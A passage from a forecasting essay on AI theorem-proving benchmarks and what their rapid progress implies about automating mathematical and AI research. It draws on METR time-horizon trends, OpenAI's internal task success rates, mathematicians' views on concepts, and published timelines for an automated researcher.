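The low end equals the present score, which cannot fall. It allows for about a one in ten chance that nobody submits a better set of proofs, since Axiom and its competitors might prefer to spend their money on open problems, which bring more attention than a nearly solved benchmark. The range is much narrower above the median than below it because 293 is only 11 problems short of a perfect score.

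### What would change the forecast

An up-to-date score would change this forecast most. If Axiom or another company had already proved 285 problems by early December, the same rate would give about 296 by June. If the leaderboard was live all autumn and no system improved, it would be better to start from 264 in late November and halve the rate again, which gives a median of about 279.

Checking for false statements would also help. In a 2025 discussion that Baksys opened in *Kimina Prover Preview*, Rute suggested running a prover on the negation of every miniF2F problem to find the errors. Doing this for the 40 unsolved problems would take little work compared with proving them. If a prover disproved 15 and the organisers left them uncorrected, the score could not exceed 289, and the present median would be impossible. If it disproved none, the median would rise by two or three problems.

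It would also help to know whether the remaining problems depend on the same missing theory. If 20 of them do, one new library could make all 20 provable in a few weeks, and the score would jump. If each needs a different theory, the score would rise more gradually. If the organisers also froze the 304 problems as a named set and required each team to report its spending, the next forecaster could set a budget instead of guessing the total from a counter.

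## What theorem proving says about automated research

If the forecast for lean-eval is right, a single Lean prover will have proved about 96% of a list of hard theorems by June 2027. People chose those theorems, stated them in Lean and already knew proofs of them. The relevance of this result to automated research depends on how much of research resembles proving a stated theorem.

### Why proving is easy to improve

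Four features of theorem proving help developers. The prover starts with a stated goal, and Lean checks every attempt exactly, using little compute. A failed attempt does no damage, so the prover can try again thousands of times. Each accepted proof is also a correct training example that no human has to mark.

Other research tasks, in mathematics and in AI, have fewer of these features:

| Research task | Stated goal | Cheap, exact check | Cheap retries | Training data from the check |
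|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No | No | Yes, but feedback is slow | Hardly any |
| Defining new concepts | Rarely | Only that the definition makes sense | Yes | None on usefulness |
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running experiments | Usually | Sometimes | Only for small experiments | Some |
| Judging results | Partly | No | Yes, but with little feedback | Little |

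A laboratory with 50 ideas for training a better model can't test them all at full scale, and it may learn only months later that it picked the wrong ones. Definitions are easy to write, but Lean doesn't check whether they are useful. It would accept "a number is pleasant if it is a multiple of 17" as readily as the definition of a prime number. Judging results is hard to automate because a correct number can still mislead. For example, many models' scores on the 2024 AIME were marked correctly but were too high, probably because problems had leaked.

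Experiments differ from proofs mainly in how long a retry takes. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times for each PutnamBench problem. Doing a one-month training run that many times in sequence would take 211 years.

Small experiments with a measurable goal are closer to proofs. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. The newer model therefore made people about 1.8 times as fast, but on a task whose result anyone can check by timing the script.

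### Growth rates in different domains

METR compares domains by how long their tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If a model has horizon h, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where β measures how much harder longer tasks are. This is the item response model again, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. On METR's software tasks β is about 0.6, so a model with a horizon of two hours would complete 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

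METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this curve to published benchmark scores and a different method to Tesla's self-driving software. The horizons are from the first half of 2025.

| Domain | Doubling time | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (practice AIME exams) | About 3 months | 50 to 200 minutes or more |
| METR's software and research tasks | About 4 months | About 100 minutes |
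| Science questions, the MATH problems and competitive programming | 2 to 6 months | 50 to 200 minutes or more |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | Similar to the above | 40 to 100 times shorter |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | About 20 months | Not comparable |
| Questions about videos | Not measurable | Length hardly affects difficulty |

The table includes competition mathematics, which is close to formal proof, but not formal proof itself. Performance improved quickly in competition mathematics and almost as quickly in software, so fast progress was not limited to mathematics. However, a program can check the answers in nearly all of these domains. METR warns that benchmark tasks are easy to score and therefore easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen.

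Differences in doubling time compound. Suppose AI can do one-minute tasks in two domains today. If the time horizon in one domain doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in five years and reaches 32,768 minutes, or about 14 working weeks. If the other doubles every 20 months, as in self-driving, it doubles three times and reaches eight minutes. METR therefore expects the date of automated AI research to depend on the last skills to be automated. A fast trend in proving theorems is weak evidence about those skills.

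METR has since updated only the software trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a long-run doubling time of 196 days. For the period since 2024, the doubling time is 109 days on the old set of tasks and 89 days on a new one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human working times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in those times could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

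The same proportional increase in time horizon can also mean different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of computer use, where horizons were only a few minutes in 2025, progress there may start quickly and then slow down.

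### Research tasks at OpenAI

The most direct evidence on automated research comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), in which the company estimated how often its agents completed researchers' tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

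These gains equal 1.8 and 2.2 a year, a little under half the rate on PutnamBench in 2025. The comparison is rough, because research tasks may vary more in difficulty than Putnam problems. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate would rise without better agents if researchers learned to delegate only suitable tasks, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers began delegating more ambitious ones.

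These percentages also lack an exact check. In OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably favours tasks with clear results. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

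We can use METR's curve to convert the November figures into time horizons. If we treat each band as its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. This is close to the pace on METR's benchmark.

The horizons at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than those from METR's benchmark, though. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

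Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. The November figures also show hardly any growth at 80%, from about 13 minutes on the March curve to about 16 on the October curve. These estimates extend the curves to tasks far shorter than those they are based on, but they suggest that agents now complete long tasks more often without having become much more dependable on short ones.

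Differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole. METR also timed people who were new to each task. A researcher who knows the code may do in two hours what would take a newcomer a day, so a two-hour task for an OpenAI researcher can be harder than one of METR's two-hour tasks.

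### Does one ability drive both?

General language models have caught up with specialised provers, which suggests that progress in theorem proving may carry over to other work. Four general models solved every problem on ProofBench, and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model on AutoformBench, also scores near the top in software engineering. Ho and colleagues' single capability number predicts the length of software tasks that models can complete. If one general ability explains all these results, progress in formal proof is also a sign of progress in research. METR's comparison supports a version of this view, suggesting that even where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes in 2025, it might do so for days or weeks within five years.

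Some of this ability extends to work that no program can check. First Proof's referees, who read proofs written in ordinary language, passed more solutions from GPT-6 Astra than from its predecessor. Abouzaid and colleagues report that, in the June batch, one system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees. But the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, and some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Experts had to find these gaps because the proofs were not written in Lean, which would have rejected them.

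Critics of transfer reply that an ability that looks general across checkable tasks may not extend to other tasks. Developers can train on all checkable tasks at once, which would make the scores rise together even if the models' judgement hardly improved. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call today's models "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple.

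METR tried to measure judgement in its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their time horizons on checkable tasks kept growing exponentially. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the failures.

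These failures are good evidence that judgement lags behind, but they don't show how fast it is improving. Nothing in the first PutnamBench scores suggested that a prover would solve every problem 25 months later. But provers could learn from Lean's checks of their proofs in that time, and no comparable check exists for whether a test is well designed. METR's staff can read perhaps a few dozen designs a week, while Lean can check thousands of proofs a day.

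Checkability doesn't explain every difference, however. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems and 25% of requests to write code that serves models to users. If success depended only on checkability, the agents should have done better at the serving code, because a program can test much of it, whereas spotting a problem in a training run takes some judgement. These two figures do not compare tasks of equal length, so the monitoring tasks may have been shorter or easier.

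### Costs and bottlenecks

Even if AI became excellent at some research tasks, the others would limit the overall gain. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose proving takes half of a mathematician's time. Making proving ten times as fast makes the research 1.8 times as fast, and making it instant only raises this to 2. OpenAI makes the same argument about its own work, where it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear.

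The September report divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. People set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

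A supporter of transfer can answer that the phases are not fixed. Agents that build and run experiments let researchers try more ideas, so choosing the right one in advance matters less. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause. The answer also applies only to ideas that a small experiment can test.

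### What proofs are for

Several leading mathematicians argue that even perfect provers would leave the main work of their subject undone. The topologist Bill Thurston wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding," not theorems by themselves. Peter Scholze says he cares most about definitions. Terence Tao expects that within a decade AI will do much of what mathematicians now spend their time on, but he thinks this will turn out not to have been the most important part of their work.

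In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis collects these views and adds an example of his own. He counts among his best results a theorem he calls "shockingly easy to prove". The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. After that, the proof took a few pages.

Bessis's argument matters for forecasting because it questions how strongly a solved problem indicates new ideas. People could rarely settle a famous conjecture without new concepts, so a proof was evidence that its author had found some. AI may be able to settle one by a long calculation, or by connecting results that no single person had read. If so, a list of famous problems solved by AI is weaker evidence of new ideas than the same list would be for people. In First Proof's pilot round, Daniel Litt noticed that human authors often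 invented useful objects and terms along the way, while the models usually did not.

Bessis also describes how the company Math Inc formalized Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions in about 200,000 lines of Lean. Lean accepts the proof, so it would count as a complete success on a benchmark. But other mathematicians can't easily build on it, because it lacks the general, reusable definitions that Mathlib's contributors write.

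The opposing view is that mathematics is a closed system with rules, like chess or Go. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave this as the reason why mathematics should be particularly easy for AI, which might far surpass people at it within about ten years. Bessis wrote his essay partly to reject the comparison. On either view, success at proving theorems is limited evidence about open-ended work, because Hinton's view implies that mathematics is unlike most research, and Bessis's implies that proving is unlike most of mathematics.

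Bessis thinks machines will probably surpass people at forming concepts too, but not as a simple continuation of current trends. He wrote in the spring of 2026, before AI had settled dozens of famous problems, so his low opinion of what models could do may be out of date. His claim about concepts is harder to test. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but in June they had no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI does this. One could count how often later papers reuse definitions that AI introduced, but that would take years.

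### Dates for an automated researcher

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September 2026 it reported reaching an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

If the success rates in the November report keep rising at the same pace in log-odds, they will reach about 92% in both bands by March 2028. An agent with that success rate would be a very capable assistant, but it would finish a project that requires ten such tasks in a row without help only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), assuming failures are independent. OpenAI's target therefore requires faster progress than this trend, agents that notice and repair their own failures, or a lot of supervision.

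Other forecasters extend METR's trend. An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, or about the start of 2029. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. As recently as August, the most optimistic of them had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. Their methods give these dates:

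| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to the current speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' own reports of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

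Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times, which matches 2 to the power 0.8. The low end of METR's range would give only 1.2 times, the value they assume for May. That would mean there had been no acceleration since the spring, which would remove much of the reason for moving the date to 2027.

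OpenAI's survey of its researchers also fits a smaller speed-up than METR's central estimate, although the survey was hypothetical and concerns a different company. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues point out that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold would be a much bigger effect than this productivity gain, because progress also depends on computing power.

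None of these dates is based directly on a mathematical result. Mathematics affects them only through Epoch AI's index, which includes mathematics benchmarks among many others. Theorem proving hardly tests research taste, the most important quantity in Lifland and colleagues' work.

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than OpenAI expected. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but AI settled dozens of famous problems in 2026. Bringing forward the expected date of an automated AI researcher by the same two years would be a mistake, because OpenAI's agents were still failing at three-quarters of their serving-code tasks in the autumn.

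The mathematical results of 2026 should still raise forecasts of automated AI research somewhat, because they make it much harder to argue that AI cannot produce original work. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance that an automated AI researcher would exist by the end of 2028, and thinks the results were 1.5 times as likely if one will exist by then as if one will not. The chance then rises to 60%. A ratio much above 1.5 is hard to defend, because exact checking would probably have produced rapid progress in mathematics even if automated AI research were still far off. The ratio should be considerably higher for forecasts of automated mathematical research, since proving theorems is a large part of that work.
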